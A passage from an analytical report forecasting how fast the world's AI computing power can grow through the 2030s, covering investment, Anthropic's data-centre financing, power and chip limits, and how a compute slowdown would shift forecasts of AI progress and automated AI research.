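A thousandfold increase is therefore unlikely to be available for $20 trillion before the late 2030s. Lower profit margins on chips could bring that date forward. Google's TPU v6e gives about 2.6 times as many operations per dollar as the average AI chip sold in late 2025, partly because Google buys from its manufacturing partners and doesn't pay Nvidia's margin. But avoiding that margin gives buyers only a one-time saving.

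### How much companies are investing

Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta invested over $210 billion in the third quarter of 2026, 84% more than a year earlier, according to Fitzgerald (2026), in *Follow the CAPEX*. Forecasts for the next few years diverge widely:

- The research firm TrendForce expects nine large cloud companies to invest $957 billion in 2026 and over $1.5 trillion in 2027, according to Telecompaper's *Hyperscaler capex to exceed USD1.5 tln in 2027*.
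- Patel (2026), in *Anthropic & OpenAI will have most of the world's compute by 2028*, expects AI investment of over $2 trillion in 2028. The interview's introduction puts the total by the end of the decade at over $10 trillion.
- Vanguard's *Hyperscaler capital expenditures (actual and consensus)* shows analysts expecting the largest cloud companies' investment to jump from $777 billion in 2026 to $1.1 trillion in 2027, and then to stay at $1.1 to 1.2 trillion through 2030.

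How fast computing capacity grows depends heavily on whether budgets keep rising. Investment by the five largest cloud companies has grown about 70% a year since 2023, while FLOP/s per dollar has improved 1.49-fold a year. Multiplied together, these give growth of about 2.5-fold a year, which matches the recent growth in AI chip sales measured by computing capacity. If budgets stopped growing, those sales would grow only about 1.5-fold a year.

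The five companies can't keep increasing investment by 70% a year from their own income. Epoch AI finds that their cash from operations grows 23% a year, and that investment was on course to overtake it around the third quarter of 2026. Oracle had already passed that point, while on current trends Microsoft won't until 2028. Once a company invests more than its operations bring in, it must draw on savings, borrow or sell shares. Alphabet has raised $85 billion by selling shares, according to The Decoder's *Hyperscalers may soon be unable to fund their AI buildout*, and The Next Web (2026) reports that the cash Amazon had left after investment fell from $26 billion to $1.2 billion in a year. All five are still profitable because accountants spread the cost of a data centre over its life.

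If investment grew only as fast as cash flow, at 23% a year, sales of computing capacity would still grow 1.8-fold a year. That is slower than the recent trend, but it would increase the stock a hundredfold within about eight years.

### How Anthropic borrowed nearly $50 billion

Lenders will finance AI companies well ahead of their revenue, as Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) shows for Anthropic. Anthropic announced plans for $50 billion of data centres in November 2025, when its annualised revenue was below $9 billion. By August 2026, Epoch AI had identified almost $50 billion of debt connected with the project.

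The larger part, $34.5 billion, pays for more than 1 GW of Google's TPU systems. A company set up for the purpose borrows the money, buys the equipment and leases it to Anthropic for five years. Anthropic's lease payments repay the lenders, who can claim the equipment if the payments stop. The lenders release the money in about 16 stages as racks arrive, so the company never owes much for equipment that hasn't been delivered.

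| Part of the debt | Amount | Interest | Protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | $6 billion | 1 point above US Treasury yields | Repaid first, Broadcom covers losses |
| A2 | $24 billion | 5.75% | Repaid first, Broadcom covers losses |
| B | $4.5 billion | 8.5% | None |

Broadcom, which earns money from every TPU, agreed to cover up to $29 billion of losses if Anthropic defaults. The B lenders accepted Anthropic's promise without Broadcom's guarantee, but they asked for 2.75 percentage points more interest than the A2 lenders. That difference slightly overstates the value of the guarantee, because it also compensates the B lenders for being repaid last.

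Another $15.2 billion pays for five data centres with 1.43 GW of IT power. The cloud company Fluidstack will rent them and supply Anthropic, and Google will cover part of the losses if Fluidstack stops paying.

Epoch AI concludes that financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit on growth, while The Information calls capital the main bottleneck. For 2026, Epoch AI has the better evidence. Microsoft cut its planned investment for the year by $5 billion because other companies delivered data-centre capacity late, not because it lacked money.

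The Anthropic deals are much weaker evidence about the 2030s. Lenders accepted only 13% of the hardware debt without a guarantee. Broadcom and its partners want to finance more than 20 GW in the same way by 2028, and guarantees on the same terms could reach almost $600 billion. A fall in AI revenue would also cause many defaults at once, while the guarantors' own sales were falling. Anthropic's revenue rose more than fivefold, to over $47 billion a year, in the first five months of 2026, so lenders have not yet seen how these loans perform in a bad year.

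### The revenue needed to pay for it

In the long run, customers have to cover the cost. Epoch AI estimates that owning and running a gigawatt of IT power costs $8.5 billion a year:

1. Servers and networks cost $26 billion. Spreading this over their life, with a return for investors, takes 24% a year, or $6.2 billion.
2. Buildings and electrical works cost $12 billion and last longer, so they take 13% a year, or $1.6 billion.
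3. Electricity costs about $0.6 billion, and staff, maintenance and taxes add the rest.

The yearly cost depends far more on how long the equipment lasts than on the price of electricity. It would be about $13 billion if servers lasted three years and $7 billion if they lasted seven.

A whole site must bring in about $6.7 billion a year per gigawatt. That is about $335 billion a year for the 50 GW of 2026, and $3.4 trillion for 500 GW in 2035, or about 2% of world output if the world economy grows 3% a year. Patel reports that Anthropic has earned as much as $50 million a year per megawatt, while the compute cost $10 to 15 million. At that rate the AI business can pay for its own growth, but Anthropic uses only a small share of the world's chips, and competition would probably lower its prices if supply grew tenfold.

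### Do larger projects take longer?

Growth might slow before it reaches any fixed limit. *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* (Second and Ho, 2025) argues that the returns are too uncertain for investors to commit to a thousandfold increase in one step, so they will invest in stages and check the results of each before paying for the next. Larger stages take longer to build, so the results arrive later and growth slows.

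| Investment by one AI company | What it has to do | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Under $30 million | Rent chips | About 0 |
| $30 million to $1 billion | Buy chips | 6 months |
| $3 billion | Build a data centre | 1–2 years |
| $10–30 billion | Build a very large data centre or a power plant | 2–3 years |
| $30 billion | Upgrade a chip factory | 2 years |
| $300 billion | Build a new chip factory | 4–5 years |

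From these figures, Second and Ho estimate that each tenfold increase in compute adds about a year to the lead time. OpenAI had about $15 billion worth of compute in 2025, and that was growing 2.2-fold a year. At that rate it would have a trillion-dollar cluster around 2030. Because lead times lengthen, Second and Ho expect it around 2035 instead. Going from $15 billion to a trillion takes less than two tenfold increases, so the lead time grows by only about two years, but the forecast slips by five because the delays accumulate from one stage to the next.

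The same idea applies to the world's stock. If it grows 2.5-fold a year, each tenfold increase takes 2.5 years, and a thousandfold increase takes 7.5 years and arrives in mid-2034. If the first tenfold increase instead takes 3.5 years, the second 4.5 and the third 5.5, a thousandfold increase takes 13.5 years and arrives in mid-2040.

Data centres have so far gone up faster than the argument implies. Epoch AI finds that a gigawatt site takes about 2.1 years to build, at the short end of the table's range for projects of that cost, and Quartz (2026) reports that the target for Colossus 2 was 12 months. Second and Ho cited an opening date of late 2029 or 2030 for Meta's Hyperion site, but Epoch AI now expects it to have the computing power of 3.7 million H100 chips by January 2028. SynMax, a satellite monitoring company, studied 138 US projects due in 2025 and found that a project's size no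 longer determined how long it took to build. OpenAI's growth has not slowed either, and its president said that it would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, three times as much as in 2025.

These figures leave out the time spent finding a site and, often, arranging a grid connection, because Epoch AI counts from when a company begins clearing land. A connection took 12 to 18 months in 2022 and now takes four years or more, according to Electrical Contractor's *How Long Does It Take to Power a Data Center?* Plans can also fail late. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* reports that OpenAI has pulled out of an expansion of its site in Abilene, Texas, and that the Ohio town of Lordstown, home to another of its sites, has banned future data centres.

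Second and Ho are therefore probably right about power and chip factories but too pessimistic about the data centres themselves. Companies can also order equipment and apply for permits before they see the results of the previous stage, which weakens the feedback. The earlier estimates of power supply and chip production already include the waits for turbines, transformers and fabs, so adding another year per tenfold increase would count those waits twice.

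### The combined estimate

The central case for the end of 2035 takes five steps:

1. Data-centre power grows from 50 to 500 GW, a factor of 10.
2. New chips in 2035 are 20 times as efficient as the average chip of 2026. The installed chips are on average about a year and a half old, and at 29% growth a year they are only 14 times as efficient.
3. Power and efficiency together allow 10 × 14 = 140 times the computing capacity.
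4. Factories could supply 250 times the capacity. The smaller figure counts, so the answer is 140.
5. Building and re-equipping the sites costs about $24 trillion from 2027 to 2035. By 2035 the yearly bill is $5 trillion, or 3% of world output.

Investment would have to grow by 20% a year to reach $5 trillion, which is slightly slower than the recent growth in the large cloud companies' cash flow. So money is not the tightest limit in this case, provided AI revenue keeps rising. Step 2 also assumes that memory, networks and cooling improve as much as processors do.

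The same method gives about a 15-fold increase in computing power by the end of 2030, with 195 GW of power and chips averaging 3.8 times today's efficiency. Factories could supply enough chips for about a 24-fold increase by then.

For the low and high cases, power in 2035 ranges from 275 to 850 GW. If chip efficiency grows by between 20 and 40% a year, the average installed chip will be 8 to 25 times as efficient as in 2026. Multiplying the two best values gives 425-fold, and the two worst give 44-fold. Both results are too extreme if power and efficiency vary independently, because two unlikely things would have to happen together. For independent factors that could be off by *a* and *b*, the combined error is

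exp √((ln *a*)² + (ln *b*)²)

Power and efficiency could each be about 1.8 times higher or lower than their central values. Combining these uncertainties with the formula gives a factor of about 2.3, compared with 3.2 if they were multiplied. This makes the range for 2035 roughly 60 to 300. The upper end is slightly above the central estimate for factories but within that estimate's margin of error.

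| | Low | Central | High | Recent trend (2.5-fold a year) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Growth by the end of 2030 | 11-fold | 15-fold | 19-fold | 39-fold |
| Growth by the end of 2035 | 60-fold | 140-fold | 300-fold | 3,800-fold |
| Growth per year after 2035 | 15% | 26% | 38% | 150% |
| 10 times | late 2030 | spring 2030 | early 2030 | mid-2029 |
| 100 times | 2039 | early 2035 | end of 2033 | end of 2031 |
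| 1,000 times | mid-2050s | 2044 | 2039 | mid-2034 |

The growth rates after 2035 are assumptions. In the central case, power grows 10% a year and efficiency 15%. In the low case they grow 5% and 10%, and in the high case 15% and 20%. The dates for a thousandfold increase are therefore much less certain than those for a hundredfold. Before 2030, the cases differ by less than a year.

### Factors that move together

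Power and efficiency partly depend on each other. When electricity is scarce, buyers pay more for efficient chips and replace old ones sooner, so efficiency gains partly offset the power shortage and narrow the range of outcomes. But strong AI revenue would fund turbine factories, fabs and chip research together, and a collapse in revenue would hurt all three. A boom could therefore push the result for 2035 towards 425, and a slump towards 44.

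Counting one improvement twice causes a far larger error. At 49% a year, FLOP/s per dollar would rise 36-fold in nine years, but this gain and the 14-fold gain in efficiency largely come from the same improvement in chips. Multiplying both by the 10-fold gain in power would give an increase of about 5,000-fold and make a thousandfold increase look easy.

### The bill in 2044

When the central case reaches a thousandfold increase, AI data centres would have 1.1 TW of power and the average chip would be 45 times as efficient as in 2026. This combination lies between the second and third routes. Factories would have to make about 15 billion H100-equivalents a year, three times the estimate for 2035. Building new sites and replacing old equipment would cost $8.5 trillion a year. That is about 4% of world output if the economy grows 3% a year, compared with just under 1% today.

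Faster economic growth, which AI itself might bring about, would make the investment easier to afford. One economic model, GATE, even implies that the world should already be investing $25 trillion in AI, a result that Second and Ho call dubious. Without faster economic growth, the recent pace can't last long. If sales of computing capacity kept growing 2.5-fold a year and each dollar bought 49% more computing every year, investment would pass $8.5 trillion in about four years.

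## AI forecasts that depend on continued growth in computing power

If computing power grows more slowly from about 2030, many AI advances forecast for the 2030s will arrive years late, while forecasts for the next two years will hardly change. The length of the delay depends mainly on whether algorithms can keep improving without more chips. Researchers disagree about this, which is a large part of why their predicted dates for very advanced AI differ by a decade or more.

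A forecast can be tested by recalculating it with slower growth in compute. This requires knowing which kind of compute it uses (the world's stock, one company's share or a single training run), how fast that compute is assumed to grow and until when. Algorithmic progress needs separate treatment because it may slow down along with compute. For example, if AI will reach some ability once effective compute has grown a thousandfold, and each year compute grows 4-fold and algorithms improve 3-fold, it will reach that ability in about 2.8 years.

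| Yearly growth in compute | Years needed if algorithms keep their pace | Years needed if algorithms slow in proportion |
|---|---|---|
| 4-fold | 2.8 | 2.8 |
| 2-fold | 3.9 | 5.6 |
| None | 6.3 | Never |

Halving the growth rate of compute, from two doublings a year to one, adds about a year in the middle column and nearly three years in the right-hand column.

### Epoch AI's forecast for 2030

In 2024 Epoch AI asked whether the compute used in the largest training runs could keep growing fourfold a year until 2030. At that rate, the largest run in 2030 would use about 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP, 10,000 times as much as OpenAI used to train GPT-4. Epoch AI estimated how much electricity, chip capacity and data one developer could get, and how large a run each would allow.

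| Limit | Supply in 2030 | Largest training run (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Power at one site | 1–5 GW | 10²⁸ to 3 × 10²⁹ |
| Power across many sites | 2–45 GW | 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ |
| Chips | 20–400 million H100-equivalents | 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰ |
| Data | 400 trillion to 20 quadrillion tokens | 6 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³² |
| Latency | – | 3 × 10³⁰ to 10³² |

The data estimate starts from about 500 trillion words of text on the indexed web and adds images, audio and video. Latency is a limit because each batch of training data has to pass through all the model's layers and back before the next batch can start. Developers can use larger batches, but beyond a certain size these improve the model little more, and extra chips no longer shorten the run.

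Epoch AI expected power to be the first limit. Its estimate of the power needed starts from Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which took 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train on 16,000 H100s:

1. At 1,700 watts per chip, including cooling and other equipment, the Llama run needed 27 megawatts.
2. A run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP is 5,000 times as large.
3. More efficient chips cut the power needed 4-fold, 8-bit arithmetic 2-fold and longer training 3-fold, or 24-fold together.
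4. The 2030 run therefore needs about 200 times as much power as Llama's, or 6 GW.

Electricity and chips have since become available faster than Epoch AI assumed. It expected AI data centres in the United States to have about 30 GW in 2030, and they already have about 25 GW. The central estimate for the world's stock of AI chips at the end of 2030 is equivalent to 750 million H100s. About 4% of that stock, running at 40% utilisation, could do 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP in 100 days, using roughly 8 GW.

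Training compute, however, seems to have grown more slowly than 4-fold a year. Our World in Data's highest estimate for any model is about 9.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP, for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026. That is 47 times the estimate for GPT-4, which was released three and a half years earlier, so compute grew about 3-fold a year. Many of the newest leading models have no estimate, so there may already have been a larger run.

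Training runs would now have to grow 3.5-fold a year to reach 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP by the end of 2030. At 3-fold a year, they would reach half that size by then. At 2-fold a year, about as fast as the world's stock of AI computing power grows in the central estimate, they would reach 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP by the end of 2030 and 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP in mid-2034.

The growth in training compute that comes from longer runs will also end. According to Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits*, runs have been getting 1.4 times as long each year and could last a full year by about 2029. Runs longer than that make little sense for a developer, because algorithms and chips keep improving. Once runs stop getting longer, growth in training compute would fall from 4-fold to 2.9-fold a year unless developers added chips faster.

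Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, a later forecast that Google DeepMind commissioned in 2025, also projected that training compute would grow about a thousandfold by 2030. It estimated that a single leading training run used about 2.5% of the world's AI chips, so runs could grow faster than the supply of chips for a time. If runs grew 4.5-fold a year by using more chips and the supply grew 2.3-fold, one run would need every chip in the world after five and a half years. Epoch AI named investor sentiment, regulation and shortages of chips or energy as the most credible reasons for a slowdown. It added that AI could improve faster than forecast if compute were not the bottleneck.

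### The compute forecast behind AI 2027

*AI 2027* is a scenario from April 2025 in which AI takes over AI research and becomes superintelligent by the end of 2027. Its supplement on computing power, *Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025), projects that the world's stock of AI computing power will grow 2.25-fold a year, because each year chips will become 1.35 times as efficient per unit of area and factories will make 1.65 times as much chip area.

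| | 2025, forecast | 2025, estimate | 2026, forecast | 2026, estimate | 2027, forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100-equivalents at year's end | 18 million | 20 million | 40 million | 50 million | 100 million |
| Data-centre power | 15 GW | 25 GW | 29 GW | 50 GW | 62 GW |

The world's stock of AI computing power is about three months ahead of the forecast. But each H100-equivalent draws about 1,000 watts, not the 700 Dean assumed, so the power needed is well above the forecast.

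Dean also expected the leading company's compute to grow 3.4-fold a year, as its share of the stock rose to 15–20%. Dean estimated that OpenAI had 460,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2024, so that rate implies 1.6 million by the end of 2025. Epoch AI estimates that it had 1.74 million in December 2025.

This success is only weak evidence that the rest of the scenario will come true. Dean describes the figures for world compute as largely independent of the story, while the figures for how a company would use its compute depend on rapid progress in AI. By the end of 2027, the leading company in the scenario runs about a million copies of a superintelligent AI at 50 times human thinking speed. This takes only 6% of its compute, because better algorithms have greatly reduced the compute each copy needs. With half as much compute, the company could still run as many copies by giving them 12%.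 A shortage would do more damage to research experiments, which take 35%.

Dean also expected spare wafer capacity to run out after 2027 and growth in chip production to fall from 1.65-fold to about 1.25-fold a year. If chip efficiency kept improving at the same rate, total compute produced would grow about 1.7-fold a year. If AI research were automated later than 2027, the later steps of the scenario would therefore take place during this period of slower growth.

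### Nesov's argument for a slowdown after 2028

Vladimir Nesov's *Slowdown After 2028* (2025) argues that training compute is growing so fast mainly because companies keep spending more on each new system, and that they can't do so for much longer.

| Year | Training system | Cost | Possible training run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 24,000 A100s | – | 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP |
| 2024 | 100,000 H100s | $4–5 billion | 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP |
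| 2026 | 400,000–500,000 Blackwell chips | $22–28 billion | 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP |
| 2028 | – | $140 billion | 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP |

The speed of these systems grows 3.55-fold a year and their cost grows 2.35-fold. At that rate, a system would cost $770 billion by 2030, which Nesov thinks nobody will pay unless AI has become a transformative commercial success. Once budgets stop growing, compute can grow only as fast as it gets cheaper, about 1.4-fold a year. Compute would grow about 2,000-fold between 2022 and 2028, and the next 2,000-fold increase would take until about 2050.

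Limited data makes the problem worse. Many leading models are sparse, meaning they use only a fraction of their weights for each token. Sparse models need less compute to reach a given quality, but more data for each weight they use. Nesov estimates that a very sparse model would need 400 trillion tokens to make the best use of 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP. Epoch AI also gives 400 trillion tokens as its low estimate of the data available in 2030, but calculated that this was enough for a training run 15 times as large. Developers can repeat their data about five times with little loss, but the 2028 run would need 1,400 trillion tokens, or 14 repetitions of a 100-trillion-token collection.

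Romeo Dean replied with a milder forecast based on chip supply. If each year chip production grows 1.3-fold and chips improve 1.2-fold, compute grows 1.56-fold a year, and another 2,000-fold increase takes 17 years instead of 22. Dean also expected lower profit margins on chips to make computing cheaper. Nesov answered that removing the margins could save at most about 60% of a system's cost, which is equivalent to less than three years of growth.

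The estimates of chips and power in the earlier sections give a similar result for the world's stock of AI computing power. In the central case, the stock grows about 2-fold a year until 2030, 1.6-fold a year until 2035 and 1.3-fold a year after that. At those rates, a 2,000-fold increase from its level at the end of 2028 would take until the early 2050s.

Nesov's date for the start of the slowdown is less certain. Total AI investment is already about $1 trillion a year and AI revenue is rising quickly, so a $140 billion system in 2028 looks affordable. But training runs have used less computing power than the hardware could provide. The 9.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP estimated for GPT-6 Astra is about a quarter of what Nesov calculated a 2026 system could do. In a comment on *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a LessWrong discussion thread, Nesov lowered a guess for a leading 2027 model from 6 × 10²⁷ FLOP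 in 8-bit arithmetic to 1.5 × 10²⁷ in 16-bit.

A slowdown in compute growth would also take time to affect AI. In another reply to Nesov, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt guessed that if compute growth slowed sharply by 2029, AI progress would not become obviously slower until around 2031 or 2032. Developers need time to learn how to use large new systems, and they can keep finding better algorithms with the computers they have.

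### From biological anchors to models of slower growth

Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report on biological anchors was an early attempt to use compute to forecast when transformative AI would arrive. Cotra estimated how much compute training such a system would take, based on comparisons with the human brain and with evolution, then forecast when a developer could afford it. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) gives the report's median forecast as 2050. Cotra assumed that the amount of computation a dollar buys would level off after growing about a millionfold. That ceiling may be too high for conventional chips, because the physical limit on their energy efficiency sets a minimum electricity cost per operation.

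Two later models, Tom Davidson's Full Takeoff Model and Epoch AI's GATE, use Cotra's method of estimating the training compute needed but add the effects of automation. In both, algorithms and chips improve faster as AI takes over more research tasks, so the forecast date depends less on how much compute companies buy.

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, calculate what slower compute growth would do. They use the time horizon, a measure from the research organisation METR. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of software task, measured by how long a human professional takes, that the model completes half the time. From 2019 to 2025 it doubled about every seven months. Their argument has four steps:

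1. The time horizon depends on effective compute, A × C, where C is training compute and A is the gain from better algorithms.
2. Researchers improve algorithms by running experiments, which use compute E. The improvement per year is proportional to A^(1−β) × E^λ, where β reflects how much harder new ideas become to find and λ how much extra experiments help.
3. For A to grow at a steady rate, A^(−β) × E^λ must stay constant, so A grows λ/β times as fast as E.
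4. If C and E grow at the same rate, effective compute grows in proportion to that rate. Time horizons do too, if a given percentage rise in effective compute always lengthens them by the same percentage.

Halving the growth rate of compute therefore halves the growth rate of time horizons. If compute stopped growing, algorithms would still improve in this model, but more and more slowly.

Whitfill and colleagues tested the last step on the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 model families, in which models of different sizes use the same algorithms. A single relationship between compute and time horizon explained 91% of the variation across 30 data points, and 95% after a correction for how efficiently each model used its compute. Extra compute seemed to help the largest models slightly less, which would make a slowdown worse.

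If compute growth slows from about 2028, as OpenAI projects, the model implies that AI able to complete month-long tasks half the time would arrive in 2033 instead of 2029. AI that completes them 80% of the time would be delayed by seven years. More demanding milestones are delayed longer because more of the progress towards them has to happen after the slowdown.

OpenAI's compute and time horizons grew at nearly the same rate in the data, so the rule can be applied directly to the central estimate for the world's stock of computing power.

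| Period | Yearly growth in compute | Time horizons double every |
|---|---|---|
| 2019–2025 | 3.3-fold | 7 months |
| 2027–2030 | 2.0-fold | 12 months |
| 2031–2035 | 1.6-fold | 19 months |
| After 2035 | 1.3-fold | 35 months |

A leading developer could do better for some years by taking a larger share of the world's chips.

Recent progress already appears faster than the model predicts. Wiblin, in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, reports that time horizons have doubled every four months since mid-2024. In the model, this pace requires compute to grow about 8-fold a year, but OpenAI's spending on compute has grown 3-fold and Anthropic's 4-fold. Even with cheaper computing, that spending is probably not enough to produce 8-fold growth. Either algorithms have started to improve faster than experimental compute alone can explain, or developers are using compute more effectively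 by training models on coding tasks. In both cases, a forecast based only on the trend in compute would have underestimated progress.

### How much progress needs more compute

Software progress has been fast. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* explains that it comes from better data as well as better algorithms. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that algorithmic progress has dominated recent growth in capabilities. Most of Anthropic's 2026 Claude models, including some of the most capable models at the time, took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, which is about five times the amount used for GPT-4.

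Kaplan nevertheless calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. The two statements are compatible because training the final model takes only a small part of a developer's compute. Anthropic used about 1.2 million H100-equivalents in December 2025. At 40% of their 16-bit speed, these chips could do 10²⁶ FLOP in two and a half days. Most of the rest of the year's compute was available for experiments, generating training data and serving customers. A limit on the size of training runs would therefore have had little effect on Anthropic in 2026, while a limit on its total compute would have reduced the experiments behind its better algorithms.

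Researchers disagree about how much AI experiments depend on large computers. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) lists the algorithms used to train leading open models and estimates the compute used to develop each one. FlashAttention, a widely used method for speeding up language models, took about 6 × 10²⁰ FLOP to develop, which one H100 GPU could perform in 18 days. According to the paper, researchers could have developed about half of the algorithms with no more than eight H100s.

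But an idea that takes little compute to develop may help much only at a large scale. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives an invented example in which a method saves 10% of the compute in a small training run but makes a large run four times as efficient. If compute stopped growing, the gains from such methods would stop growing too, and past estimates of algorithmic progress would overstate future progress.

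Davidson thinks the error is small if companies measure progress from one model to the next. In a hypothetical example, a company trains a model with 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and last year's algorithms would have needed 10²⁶ FLOP to match it. The gain looks like 3.3-fold, but testing the new algorithms at last year's scale of 10²⁵ FLOP might show a 2.5-fold gain. Davidson asks AI companies to publish real figures.

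Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, measured gains in training efficiency at a fixed small scale. They combined public model designs and data collections from each year between 2019 and 2025, trained models with up to 10¹⁹ FLOP and compared their scores on ten tests. Better data made training 12 times as efficient, and better model designs made it 3.7 times as efficient. Together, these gains made training 44 times as efficient over six years, or 1.9-fold a year. Whitfill and colleagues estimate 3.5-fold a year from larger models. Part of the difference may come from methods that work better at larger scale, but the tests also differ, and public designs and data may lag behind those of the leading companies.

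History also suggests that AI progress needs computing power as well as ideas. MIT FutureTech's *How Much Would It Have Cost Claude Shannon to Train Claude Opus?* points out that many of the basic ideas in AI date from the 1950s and 1960s, when researchers lacked the computers to use them. Growth in compute since then has made those ideas useful and allowed researchers to find new ones. The evidence from 2026 shows that AI can improve quickly for a year or two without much larger training runs, but developers' total compute was growing quickly throughout, so it doesn't show that the same pace could last for a decade on a fixed stock of chips.

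### Three feedback loops

AI could also change the pace of progress by doing the research itself. Forethought distinguishes three feedback loops in which better AI improves something that leads to still better AI. The third, described earlier, involves robots building chip factories. The table gives Forethought's rough estimates.

| Loop | Work that AI takes over | Delay in each cycle | Chance that progress keeps accelerating | Room for growth in effective compute |
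|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | AI research | About 3 months | 50% | 12 orders of magnitude |
| Chip technology | Research and design at chip companies | Many months | 65% | 6 orders of magnitude |
| Chip production | Building and running factories | Years | 80% | 5 orders of magnitude |

All three chances, including the 80% for chip production, apply only after full automation. The 12 orders of magnitude for software are especially uncertain. Forethought assumes that the first AI to match top human experts takes 10²⁹ FLOP to train, while a person learns with the equivalent of about 10²⁴. Matching human efficiency would save five orders of magnitude, and Forethought guesses that another seven are possible.

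Whether a loop accelerates depends on how many times its output doubles when the research effort doubles. Forethought estimates 1.2 for software, with a range of 0.4 to 3.6. If doubling software efficiency also doubles the amount of research AI can do, then at 1.2 each doubling of efficiency takes 11% less time than the one before and progress speeds up, while at 0.4 each takes 2.8 times as long and progress soon fades.

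If the world stopped building chip factories, the production loop would stop but the other two could continue. Existing factories would keep replacing old chips with better ones. At 2026 output, with chips lasting five years, the stock of chips would level off at about three times its present size. If those chips did five times as much computing per wafer, total computing power would reach about 15 times its present level, provided there was enough electricity. If total computing power stopped growing, only the software loop would remain.

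The software loop might not get far on its own, because AI researchers, like human ones, would need computers for their experiments. *My picture of the present in AI* estimates that AI tools made engineers at leading companies about 1.6 times as fast but sped up overall AI progress by only 15 to 20%. Engineering is only part of the research, and experiments still take as much compute as before. Wiblin thinks that replacing all of Anthropic's staff with AI might only double the pace of research if compute is the bottleneck, or might raise it 10- or 20-fold.

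More recent evidence points to a larger effect. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that Anthropic's models are improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, and that most of the speedup probably comes from AI helping with research. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check how much of the speedup came from extra compute. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, expects AI's growing role in research to speed up progress further even if training runs don't get much larger, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026).

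### Two forecasts from November 2026

The software loop is also the main disagreement between Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, and Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the people behind *AI 2027*. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) interviewed them together in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*.

| | Erdil | Kokotajlo |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of AI better than any human expert before 2029 | About 20% | Over 50% |
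| Date for automation | Median of 2040 for full automation | AI research fully automated in 2027, slightly more likely than not |

Erdil describes the dispute as one about how much progress AI could make in AI research with a fixed amount of compute. If it could use that compute more and more efficiently, it might make ten years of progress in six months. Erdil gives this a 10 to 20% chance over the next three years, because the evidence is too weak to justify a higher estimate. Kokotajlo expects a large acceleration of this kind once AI does all the research, and thinks AI's weaknesses, such as its need for huge amounts of data, would then disappear fairly quickly.

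A shortage of chips or electricity in the 2030s would come too late to change Kokotajlo's forecast much. The world's stock of compute should grow about 4-fold by the end of 2028 in the central estimate, or 6-fold at the recent pace, so even a large error in the growth rate makes little difference by then. The same is mostly true of Dwarkesh Patel's forecast, in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), that automated research will lead to superintelligence by 2030.

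Compute matters much more if the feedback loop of AI improving its own software turns out to be weak. Wiblin considers fully automated AI research plausible in 2028 but sees a real chance that it takes until the mid-2030s. If that hasn't happened by 2030, Wiblin expects progress to slow, because AI will already have taken most of the chip production it can get from phones and PCs. The AI Futures Project, which published *AI 2027*, also models slower growth in compute and the research workforce in later years, which spreads the later part of its forecast over more years.

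A forecast date such as Erdil's 2040 depends heavily on the estimate of computing power. By the end of that year, the world's stock of AI computing power could be 120 to 1,500 times its present size, with a central estimate of about 450. It would have passed a thousandfold increase at the high end, but would still be more than a decade away from one at the low end.
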